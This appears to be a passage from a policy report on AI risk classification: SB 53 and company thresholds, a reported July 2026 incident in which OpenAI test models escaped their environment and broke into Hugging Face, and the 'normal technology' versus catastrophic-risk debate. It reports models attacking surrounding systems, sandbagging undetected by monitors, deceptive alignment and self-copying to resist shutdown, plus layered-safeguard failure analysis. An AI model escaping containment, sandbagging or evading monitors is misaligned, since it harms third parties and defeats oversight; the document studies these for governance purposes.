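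Lawmakers accepted these limits partly to get the bill passed. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *SB 53* (2025), listed the changes they made to answer opponents. They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, removed models below the computing threshold, and took away the Attorney General's power to adjust which developers the law covers. They added the exclusions for public information and share prices in the same round of changes. The committee also reported that an earlier draft set the casualty threshold at more than 100 deaths, so the final law is stricter on that point.

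New York's RAISE Act is now close to California's SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments modelled on SB 53, including its computing and revenue thresholds. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has since followed with SB 315, which uses the same term, "critical safety incident", for the events developers must report.

### How companies turn threat models into thresholds

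SB 53 leaves the choice of thresholds to developers, so much of the classification is set out in the companies' own policies. Companies usually start with a threat model. For example, staff might imagine a person with basic scientific training who wants to cause a disease outbreak, and ask which steps that person could not manage alone. They set the threshold at the point where a model would supply the missing expertise. They then look for tests that estimate whether a model would provide that help, because nobody can run the real experiment.

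OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It includes a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do in 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Standing harm would usually fail the last test because it builds up slowly and can often be corrected. OpenAI defines "severe" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, a far higher threshold than California's.

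Each tracked category has two thresholds. A model rated "High" could make an existing way to cause severe harm easier, and needs safeguards before release. A model rated "Critical" could create a new one, and also needs safeguards during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends a rating, the company's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

The *Frontier Governance Framework* uses three tiers instead. Its first tier covers models that add little to what people can already do. The upper two show how general the descriptions are:

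| Risk | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits flaws that matter in practice | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out a new kind of attack from a general goal |
| Biological and chemical threats | Gives a novice meaningful help towards a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process through connected equipment |
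| Loss of control | Matches an expert on long tasks and can reliably evade several kinds of monitoring | Surpasses the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out evasion of human control |
| Harmful manipulation | Not yet defined | Not yet defined |

*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation, the subject of the empty row, as a critical risk. A year later an OpenAI framework covered the subject again, presumably because the EU's Code lists it. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release suits this risk better than testing beforehand. That may be right, but it means that no test result can move a model into a higher class.

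Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has a threshold for manipulation. Google DeepMind sets its thresholds, which it calls critical capability levels, by identifying the main routes to severe harm and the minimum ability a model would need to play a part in them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has separate thresholds for help with known chemical and biological weapons and with novel ones, and another for AI that speeds up AI research. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind. Similar test results can therefore have different consequences depending on which company trained the model.

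The legal force of a promise also depends on which document contains it. OpenAI's pledge to halt development at the Critical level is in the *Preparedness Framework*, which is voluntary under US law. OpenAI names the *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under SB 53, and a large developer that does not follow its SB 53 framework risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. In the *Frontier Governance Framework*'s section on safety mitigations, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, which is a weaker commitment than a pledge to halt development.

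### Capability observed and capability expected

A threshold can take effect when a developer sees a capability or when it expects one. Waiting for the capability is simpler to justify, but models improve between tests. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (December 2025) reported OpenAI's results on a capture-the-flag exercise, a hacking contest in a controlled setting. GPT-5 scored 27% in August, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November.

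That is a rise of 49 percentage points in three months. A developer that tested every three months and wanted a warning before its models reached 80% would have had to set the alarm at about 31%. The margin between the alarm and the level of concern has to be roughly the speed of progress multiplied by the time between tests, though progress is rarely so even and a hacking contest is only a rough guide to real attacks. Google DeepMind's framework includes such a margin, with alert thresholds meant to go off before a model reaches a critical level.

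OpenAI announced that it would plan as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity, and it treated a model as High for the first time about two months later. The *Frontier Governance Framework* describes an intermediate approach. OpenAI has treated a model as over a threshold, without direct evidence that the model had crossed it, because it could not rule that out, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the lower rating.

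In June 2025, as its models approached a High rating for biology, OpenAI set out the safeguards it was strengthening. A month later it released ChatGPT Agent, which, as Axios noted, was rated High. Under a rule that counted only observed capability, OpenAI could have waited for that model's test results before working on those safeguards.

An expected trigger gives a developer time to build safeguards before it needs them, but leaves outsiders with much less to check. They can repeat a test on a released model, while a forecast depends on internal data and on the judgement of a company with a commercial interest in the answer. A company could declare a threshold early to look responsible, or put it off by forecasting slower progress. The label also describes what a developer expects to build, so it may be a poor guide to the model people are using today.

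### Had OpenAI's models reached "Critical"?

In July 2026, two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had rated Sol High for cybersecurity. Within days, several critics argued that the incident belonged at the Critical level, at which OpenAI had pledged to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

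Nolan (2026) collected the critics' arguments in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, thought the unreleased model appeared to meet the criteria and asked whether OpenAI disputed this. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, thought a plain reading of the policy supported the critics. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network wanted OpenAI to explain how the threshold worked if this incident did not cross it. OpenAI did not answer the question about the rating. It called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report after a review.

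The wording made the question hard to settle. A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions, the first of which is that it can produce working exploits, without human intervention, for previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many hardened, real-world critical systems. Johnson accepted that this left room for dispute, because nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the flaws in this case were severe enough. One successful break-in also cannot show what a model could do against many systems.

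The second condition, which has neither of these requirements, is met if a model can devise and carry out a new attack strategy from start to finish against a hardened target, given only a general goal. The critics had a better case here, since the models had worked for days and tried one approach after another. Their case still depended on whether Hugging Face was a hardened target, whether the strategy was new, and how general the goal had been, and reasonable people could disagree on all three after reading the same logs.

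In a similar dispute in February, critics claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated High for cybersecurity, without the misalignment safeguards its policy required. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated this ability. Johnson pointed out in July that the models in the Hugging Face incident clearly had it.

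OpenAI answered indirectly on 7 August. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it rated previous models, including Sol, as High and announced that it could not rule out Critical for Astra, a forthcoming model that had played no part in the incident. OpenAI later rated Astra Critical and described it as the first model at that level. The unreleased model from July therefore never received the rating, and OpenAI does not explain in its announcements which part of the definition that model failed to meet.

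In the meantime, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. Smaller-scale training continued. The incident therefore led to some of what a Critical rating would have required, though OpenAI had rated no model Critical at the time.

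The evidence on Astra came from purpose-built tests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, reports that Astra got a perfect score on a benchmark of known security flaws. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen these flaws in training, so it built a new set from 20 recent ones, and Astra again did much better than Sol. In assessments led by human experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI concluded from these results that Astra was Critical. Its plain-language summary of the rating refers to "many well-protected systems" but leaves out "of all severity levels", the phrase that had caused the trouble in July.

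OpenAI released the model two days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the safeguards that came with it, including monitoring of every task in which the model uses tools. A Critical rating thus meant a delay of weeks and tighter controls, but it did not prevent public release. The company based the rating on its own investigation, although it had announced in August that it would also work with government agencies and selected safety organisations to test the model.

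The definitions may change. In August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a revision was under way. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described a framework for its new practices as still in progress. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) still sorts its assessments into the same three categories and two levels.

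### How well the thresholds stand in for danger

Computing power is a practical measure because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, and outsiders can estimate the amount from the chips. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend changes to the definitions every year from January 2027, and to consider both advantages when it does.

A fixed computing threshold becomes less reliable over time because the same amount of computing produces more capable models every year. Suppose better methods cut the computing needed for a given skill to a third each year. A skill that took 10^26 operations would then take 10^25 after about 2.1 years (ln 10 / ln 3), so a developer could build an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the computing at which California's threshold is set. The legislature anticipated this problem in SB 53, which includes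 a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and require another law.

California's SB 53 also leaves a gap for modified models. If a start-up strips the safeguards from an openly available frontier model, the result is probably still a frontier model, because the law counts the computing used in the original training run. But the start-up has not used that much computing itself, so it is probably not a frontier developer and has no duties under the law. The law also covers only models designed for general use, so a specialised biology model can fall outside it at any size. Conversely, a developer that uses computing inefficiently can exceed the threshold with a mediocre model. The EU lets such a developer argue for an exception, but SB 53 does not.

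Revenue indicates how much paperwork a company can afford, but it is a poor guide to the company's models. A laboratory could spend $2 billion of investors' money on training, earn $50 million from customers, and not have to publish a framework or assess catastrophic risk. It would still have to produce the short report and the incident reports. The law uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a fast-growing company also gets a grace period. A large retailer that trained one unremarkable model above the computing threshold, however, would have every duty, because its grocery sales count toward its revenue.

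Casualty figures come closest to what people fear, but someone has to predict them. The phrase "foreseeable and material" specifies no probability, so two honest assessors can disagree about the same model. They may also use different thresholds. California's is 51 people, OpenAI's voluntary policy starts at thousands, and Chin's paper gives several million deaths as an example of a catastrophe. The single-incident requirement excludes any harm that builds up over many small incidents, even if the total is enormous.

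The monetary threshold may be too broad. In February 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. If a frontier model had carried out the theft unsupervised, it would have been in the same legal class as a biological attack that killed thousands. Grouping the two makes less sense if the concern is mass death than if it is models committing serious crimes on their own.

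Capability thresholds track the danger more closely, but tests can miss abilities. The *Frontier Governance Framework* treats one round of test results as a lower bound, since users may find better ways to elicit abilities. Thresholds can also be poorly set. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, calls the High cyber threshold vague and the Critical one extremely high. It also warns that AI might greatly strengthen human hackers before it automates their work, in which case a threshold based on automation would be reached too late.

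False alarms also have drawbacks. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including the work of cybersecurity defenders, and it limited access to the model's most advanced cyber abilities at launch. The company estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed for the monitored activity. A developer that rated every model Critical as a precaution would impose these burdens on users of models that posed little danger.

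A model's ability to cause harm also differs from its inclination to do so. OpenAI based a test on the Hugging Face incident to see whether a model facing very hard tasks would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing the work. Sol, the lower-rated model, tried to in 56% of the tests without its production safeguards, while the higher-rated Astra never did. A ranking by capability alone would put Astra first, although only Sol misbehaved in this test. However, a September revision to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings. The card also reports that Astra, when told to underperform on a test, could do so without the monitors noticing.

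## The view that AI failures are ordinary engineering problems

Capability thresholds such as OpenAI's "Critical" level locate the danger in the model itself. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think the danger lies mostly elsewhere. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed almost everything, but over decades and through the choices of people and organisations.

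They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but deny that a more capable system automatically gains more power, because people decide what to connect it to. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which they published five months later, reduces the argument to a causal chain. Before a new capability affects society, someone has to build a product, and people have to change how they work to use it. Benefits and harms arise at the end of the chain, when people deploy the system, so there are many points at which to catch a problem.

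### Proving reliable in lesser roles

Narayanan and Kapoor's main safety argument is that organisations won't trust a system with a consequential job until it has done well in less important ones. They apply this to the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible seizes the world's resources to do so. Suppose someone asks a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible, and it ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it, so, they argue, a system that took commands this literally would never gain access to the world's resources.

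Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence that unsafe products lose out comes from self-driving cars. Waymo expanded cautiously and has the best safety record of the four companies they compare. Cruise was more aggressive, had worse results and lost its licence, and its owner gave up on the business. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a lax safety culture. But Narayanan and Kapoor also note that social media companies arguably neglected the safety of their recommendation algorithms, and neither customers nor regulators forced them to change. Unsafe products lose out only if someone can see the harm and trace it to the product, which is easy after a car crash but very hard when an algorithm causes social harm.

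Narayanan and Kapoor also discuss a tool that Epic, a supplier of hospital software, sold to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis. The tool looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. They use the case to explain why hospitals are slow to adopt complex models, but it is awkward for their view because a faulty system passed its tests and reached a consequential role. The fault was ordinary and engineers could repair it, but by then hospitals were using the tool on patients.

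The fullest reply to the essay is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), by the AI Futures Project, the research group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes humans within a few years. The reply argues that the most aggressive adopters will set the pace, while Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious. In mid-2025, after an update, the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" in public posts. Its developer, xAI, took it down briefly, and millions of people then went back to asking it factual questions. At around the same time, the US Defense Department signed contracts with four AI companies, including xAI, which evidently was not disqualified from a more serious role by Grok's failure in a minor one.

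The AI Futures Project also cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in their guide that such figures often mix risky uses with mundane ones, such as transcribing notes. In a 2024 American Medical Association survey, about 12% of doctors said they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% a year earlier. Both figures predate today's models, and neither measures how often doctors followed bad advice.

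### Deception as an engineering problem

A system that behaves well only because someone is testing it is harder to detect and remove. Researchers call this deceptive alignment, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception. They call it a "mere engineering problem", but an important one that developers should work on before and throughout deployment. Developers can examine a model's internals, use other AI systems to look for deception, and place further defences outside the model.

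A good record is weaker evidence of safety if dangerous systems can hide their behaviour during tests. Suppose 1% of systems are dangerous, and a dangerous one has an even chance of failing each test. If a system passes ten tests, the probability that it is dangerous falls to about one in 100,000. But if dangerous systems recognise tests and always behave well in them, the probability stays at 1% however many tests a system passes. Only a test that the system cannot recognise, or an inspection of its internals, would lower it. The argument about lesser roles therefore assumes that developers can detect deception, so it cannot replace methods for detecting it.

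Narayanan and Kapoor later conceded much of this point. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), a joint statement with three *AI 2027* authors, says that alignment is unsolved, meaning that nobody knows how to train AI systems to act reliably on people's values and expectations. It also says that, on the current path, AI systems will continue to be misaligned, often in ways that evaluations miss. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that a badly misaligned system would fail its early tests. The statement concludes that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and never give it enough power to cause a catastrophe, which makes safety depend mainly on limits that people impose from outside.

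### Defences outside the model

Narayanan and Kapoor had trusted such limits most from the start. Their main example is phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into giving away passwords. A model asked to write a persuasive email cannot tell whether it is for marketing or fraud. If its developer trains it to refuse, it will either turn away honest users or miss dishonest ones. Email filters and browser warnings, however, work no matter who or what wrote the message. For biological weapons, Narayanan and Kapoor would rely on screening and controls over materials and equipment.

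People who hold this view expect ordinary engineering defences to contain a misaligned system. Least privilege, a rule from computer security, gives a program only the access its task requires. Circuit breakers stop a system automatically when it crosses a safety limit. Regulators added new ones to stock trading after the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part.

These defences have the practical advantage of working even when nobody has classified the problem. A pump that physically cannot deliver a dangerous dose protects the patient whether the wrong number came from a conversion mistake, a hacker or a misaligned model.

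The AI Futures Project agrees that outside controls are valuable while AI is close to human level, because they give people more time, but doubts that they would work against a much more capable system. It borrows a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, who divides attackers into Mossad (the Israeli intelligence service) and everyone else. A good password stops everyone else, but an organisation that has to worry about Mossad also has to ask whether its own staff are loyal. For AI systems, that is the question of alignment. The disagreement is therefore partly about how capable AI will become. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that AI will not become meaningfully more capable than people assisted by AI. If they are wrong, the case for relying on outside controls is much weaker.

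### What makes a risk speculative

In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or not, so the true probability was 0% or 100%, and further measurements settled which. If an analyst puts the risk of nuclear war in the next decade at 10%, that number mostly reflects the many ways events could unfold, and no measurement today is likely to settle it.

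Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative when people do not know whether the true risk is zero, but further observation or research could settle the question. A possible asteroid impact is a speculative risk, while nuclear war is not. They also consider catastrophic misalignment speculative, because the argument for it rests on assumptions that may or may not hold for the AI systems people build.

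A speculative risk may be large, and the definition does not imply that anyone should ignore it. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to make reducing uncertainty a main goal of policy, by funding research and monitoring how people use AI and how it fails. They reject basing policy on a comparison between the cost of prevention and the estimated probability of catastrophe multiplied by the damage.

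They argue that a sound probability estimate needs either a record of similar events, which car insurers have, or an exact model, which poker players have. Neither exists for AI catastrophe, and forecasters' guesses often differ by orders of magnitude. Suppose a restriction would cost $10 billion and would certainly prevent a catastrophe that would do $100 trillion of damage. If the catastrophe has a 1% probability, the expected benefit is $1 trillion, 100 times the cost. At one in 100,000, the expected benefit is $1 billion, a tenth of the cost. The restriction might also make things worse. They also argue that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

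### The objection to setting such risks aside

The AI Futures Project considers the category incoherent. Someone with perfect foreknowledge would put the risk of nuclear war, like the risk from AI, at 0% or 100%, and ordinary forecasters have no objective figure for it. The middle half of estimates on the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 between 16% and 40%, and two groups of skilled forecasters differed tenfold on the yearly risk of dying in one. For both nuclear war and AI, an unknown fact could be decisive, such as whether China's leader plans to invade Taiwan soon or whether future AI systems will behave like agents.

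The group also argues that the category would be dangerous even if it were coherent. In early March 2020, some people doubted that COVID-19 would become a pandemic because the forecast relied on unproven assumptions, such as the virus spreading as well in other countries as in China. The assumptions were plausible and turned out to be true. The group thinks the doubters mistakenly treated deep uncertainty as evidence of safety.

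The charge of incoherence goes a little too far, because knowing which uncertainties research could soon reduce is useful, at least for deciding what research to fund. But the two kinds of uncertainty differ only in degree, and catastrophic misalignment probably involves both. Even if researchers proved that a certain type of system could turn against its operators, the risk would still depend on what people later did with it. The COVID example is a stronger objection, because the definition doesn't tell a regulator what to do before the research is finished. Astronomers had seven years' notice of the asteroid's possible arrival, but AI developers offer no such timetable, and some harms might be irreversible.

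Narayanan and Kapoor also apply their standard of evidence unevenly. They take seriously the risk that AI will erode social trust. The AI Futures Project points out that nobody has a precise model of that risk either. They can point to similar disruption from earlier technologies, but this is looser evidence than they require for claims about catastrophe.

Their published answer does not address most of this. In the guide, they write that the reply mostly fails to engage with their argument, and they decline to rebut it point by point. They respond on the speed of adoption and on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, but do not defend the idea of a speculative risk. The AI Futures Project read the essay as advice to neglect such risks, though it accepted that the essay did not explicitly recommend this.

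### The case against extraordinary intervention

The journalist Derek Thompson accepted Kapoor and Narayanan's economics but not their view of safety. They responded to his *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026) in a second essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, published in May 2026. By their account, Thompson thinks AI is abnormal because its risks surprise even its developers, and he thinks this can justify extraordinary rules to stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

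Kapoor and Narayanan treat "extraordinary" as a matter of degree. An intervention is more extraordinary if it restricts people because of anticipated rather than demonstrated harm, if it burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or if it bypasses normal lawmaking, for example through an emergency declaration. The more of these features it has, the stronger its justification must be. By this measure, California's SB 53 is fairly mild. It is based on anticipated harm, but a legislature passed it and it mainly requires disclosure. Requiring a licence for every new model, or banning models that anyone can download, would be much more extraordinary.

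They expect restrictions on access to AI to take a lot of effort and still let some people through. Controlling nuclear weapons has taken a treaty, an international agency and decades of diplomacy, and it was feasible only because the weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no equivalent bottleneck. Downloadable models are only months behind the best closed ones, so restrictions delay access by a few months at most, and governments that wanted a longer delay would have to keep tightening them. The essay's alternative is resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. This includes helping hospitals, schools and power grids find and fix their security flaws, and screening orders for synthetic DNA more carefully.

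Kapoor and Narayanan concede in the essay that attackers do not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, so the argument from slow adoption, which was central in 2025, does not apply to misuse. They also concede that the transition will probably be rough, as in the early years of the internet, when teenagers could bring down major websites. Resilience then depends on governments passing laws, funding defences and coordinating agencies. Kapoor and Narayanan say the US federal government does these things badly, and they warn that if it fails to improve, it may have to take extraordinary measures anyway.

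Milton Mueller of Georgia Tech, who has studied information technology policy for four decades, reaches a similar position for different reasons. In a paper for the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, he examined whether AI threatens human existence. According to Georgia Tech, he found no agreed definition of artificial general intelligence, the all-powerful autonomous system that people fear, and concluded that society shapes how far AI can go. He thinks computer scientists focus on how AI works and are poor at placing it in its social and historical context. He also thinks the right policy depends on the application.

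This is a good reason to distrust predictions about "AGI" in general, but a weaker reason to distrust a specific threat model. OpenAI's cybersecurity threshold, for example, describes attacks on well-defended systems and does not depend on a definition of general intelligence.

### What follows for classification

On this view, regulators should classify uses, and the authority that already covers a sector should regulate the AI used in it. A medical regulator would handle the dosing assistant, and employment rules would cover a hiring tool. But Narayanan and Kapoor also criticise lists of "high-risk" domains like the EU's. They suspect that risk varies more between tasks within a domain than between domains. An insurer might use AI to read scanned forms or to decide claims, and only the second use is highly consequential. The AI Act's exemption for narrow procedural tasks partly addresses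 this criticism.

Narayanan and Kapoor also want better records of AI failures. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, relies on news reports, so it misses failures that journalists don't notice. Narayanan and Kapoor support compulsory reporting of adverse events, protection for whistleblowers and transparency rules for developers of high-stakes AI. They would not create a separate regime for hypothetical catastrophes. Treating bioterrorism as an AI risk, for instance, could divert effort from defences that work whether or not a bioterrorist uses AI.

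They sort resilience measures by what would happen if their view of AI proved wrong. Early warning systems and incident reports would help either way. Open model releases and competition among developers would spread the means of defence, but might make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend pursuing these measures cautiously and being ready to change course.

### Models at work before release

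The argument about lesser roles is plausible for a hospital choosing software, but much less plausible for a laboratory that uses its own model before release. As the AI Futures Project notes, AI companies are lightly regulated, skilled at using AI and quick to adopt their latest models. A new model may also get substantial computing resources on its first day, because testing is meant to find out what it can do.

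Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* (2026) noted that the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 were still being tested. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) reports other incidents involving OpenAI agents under evaluation, including an attack on a software repository. Kapoor and Narayanan present their position as a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities.

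A defender of the view could say that testing is itself a lesser role, and that these models failed in it before they reached customers. But they had already harmed another company. The defender could instead count the tests as deployment, which would preserve the claim that harm comes from deployment. Deployment would then begin long before release, however, and a regulator who looked only at customers' uses would act too late.

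The 2025 joint statement goes beyond regulating AI by its use. Kapoor and colleagues wanted independent auditors to evaluate systems during training as well as at the end. They also agreed that rapid, secret gains in capability inside a company would be dangerous and potentially catastrophic.

### What would count against the view

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI's effects will be slow even if capabilities advance rapidly, so impressive new models alone would not refute their view. In the joint statement, they expected AI to match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years.

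Kapoor and colleagues write that the normal technology view would have failed or stopped being useful if developers built and deployed "strong AGI" within a decade of the statement. The statement defines strong AGI roughly as AI that can do virtually everything people can do, just as well but faster and more cheaply. In a footnote to their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor also say that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. They explained at the time that they seldom discussed the subject because bottlenecks outside the technology would still apply. By November 2026, when Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a new research organisation in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, they wanted more evidence on several subjects, including the prospects for recursive self-improvement.

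Some of their predictions are easier to check. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They also suggested tracking how quickly people adopt AI for consequential tasks. A commenter in *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, recalls Narayanan saying in an interview that a fairly general personal assistant that worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026 would significantly change his evaluation. That period is almost over. AI agents can now do many of an assistant's jobs, so whether they meet his test depends on how reliable they must be to count as working.

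Most of these tests concern the pace of change, and the guide treats the economic and safety arguments as largely separate. The safety argument is that people can control AI without solving alignment, and that controlling it does not look especially hard. Its clearest test is in cybersecurity, where Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restricting access to AI unless the balance between attack and defence changes. That condition would be met if attackers with AI kept breaking into well-defended systems faster than defenders with AI could repair them.

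## The view that catastrophic threats are a separate class

Researchers who put catastrophic threats in a separate class think that some AI dangers will not give defenders a chance to recover. Defenders who lose to an attacker can usually repair the flaw before the next attack. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), written for the Center for AI Safety, a US research organisation, is an early statement of this view. It sorts the dangers by source: malicious use, races between companies or countries, accidents in the organisations that build AI, and "rogue AIs", which pursue goals against human interests.

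*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* treats only rogue AIs as a risk unique to the technology, and some of its examples are plainly engineering faults. In one, OpenAI researchers cleaning up code accidentally flipped the sign of the reward used to train a model. The training then rewarded what it should have penalised, and overnight the model learned to produce hateful and sexually explicit text. The mistake was easy to fix once someone noticed it. The case for a separate class concerns dangers that people cannot notice and then fix in this way, because the harm is irreversible, the cause adapts, or disasters are too rare to show up in the record.

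### Harm that allows no second attempt

People often say that aviation rules are "written in blood" because regulators learned from crashes. Hendrycks and colleagues want regulators to write the rules for AI before a catastrophe. The basic reason, which Grey and Segerie (2025) give in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, is that nobody can learn from a failure that humanity does not survive or never recovers from. They call the risk of such a failure existential, and use "catastrophic" for a risk that affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but from which recovery is possible.

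Both categories involve far more casualties than California's threshold requires. After a disaster that barely crossed that threshold, investigators could still find the cause and regulators could change the rules. Irreversibility alone therefore cannot justify a legal class as broad as California's. The case for preventing smaller catastrophes, rather than learning from them afterward, is that too many people would die.

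Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who has warned about advanced AI for decades, set out a recent version of the argument in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026). His main examples are space probes. NASA's engineers knew that nobody could repair the Viking 1 lander on Mars, so they designed it to accept software updates by radio. In 1982, an update meant to protect its battery accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna. The lander could no longer receive updates, so the engineers could not correct the mistake.

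Testing also has limits. NASA lost the Mars Observer in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The likely cause was fuel vapour that had leaked and built up over 11 months in zero gravity, which no test on Earth had reproduced. Yudkowsky thinks superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, poses a worse version of this problem, because developers can safely experiment only on systems too weak to kill everyone and must then rely on the results for systems that could. He compares this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether to trust them with a billion, when the borrower can work out which sum is worth stealing.

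Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reject the sharp line between "before" and "after". They founded the AI company Mechanize, so they have a commercial interest in the question. They point out that Microsoft would be hard to shut down but could not take over the world, and they expect AI systems to pass through a similar middle stage, in which people can observe and correct problems. OpenAI made its models much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 by releasing them and patching the problems it noticed. A commenter in the LessWrong forum discussion *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* replies that gradual change does not remove the gap, because people would still have to generalise from failures they survived to failures they would not.

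Yudkowsky accepts that experiments on weaker systems are informative but doubts they are informative enough. In the comments on *Irretrievability*, one reader calls this a quantitative disagreement about how much of the learning carries over, and says the essay's arguments cannot settle it. That seems right. Barnett and colleagues also have no figure for how much carries over.

Two other commenters make the idea easier to apply. One defines a critical attempt as one that is likely to prevent further attempts. By that definition, an approaching asteroid may only set a deadline, because there could be time for a second mission if the first fails. The other compares how fast a system goes off course with how fast people can notice and correct it. The July 2026 incident gives one measurement of the delay in noticing. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, a memo by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien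 from the think tank IAPS, reports that the models began their escape around 9 July and that OpenAI found no evidence of it until 18 or 19 July. Correction was still possible, because Hugging Face, the victim, had already detected and stopped the intrusion.

### Causes that search for a gap

Hendrycks and colleagues observe that oil spills and nuclear contamination, though hard to clean up, do not resist the people cleaning them up. An AI system with its own goals might resist, for instance by copying itself in case someone switched it off. Human attackers adapt too. This matters because, according to the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), developers increasingly rely on defence in depth, which means using several layers of safeguards. Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend this strategy, comparing the layers to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, but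 harm gets through only where the holes line up.

Suppose a model is trained to refuse harmful requests, a filter checks its output, and a monitor reviews its activity. Each of these three safeguards fails once in 100 cases. If the failures are independent, all three fail together in 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 of cases, or one in a million. But suppose that in one case in 1,000, something defeats all three at once, such as a harmful task that resembles routine work. All three then fail together in slightly more than one case in 1,000, about a thousand times as often.

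Each safeguard can still fail once in 100 cases overall, so testing the three separately would give the same results in both situations. Adding a fourth safeguard with the same weakness would barely help.

Copies of ordinary software share weaknesses too, but an adaptive opponent adds persistence. The table shows the chance of at least one complete breach if every attempt is a fresh draw and nobody intervenes:

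| Attempts | Independent safeguards | Safeguards with the shared weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 0.001% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.3% | 95% |

A real attacker would do better than this, because failed attempts provide clues and a successful method can be used again.

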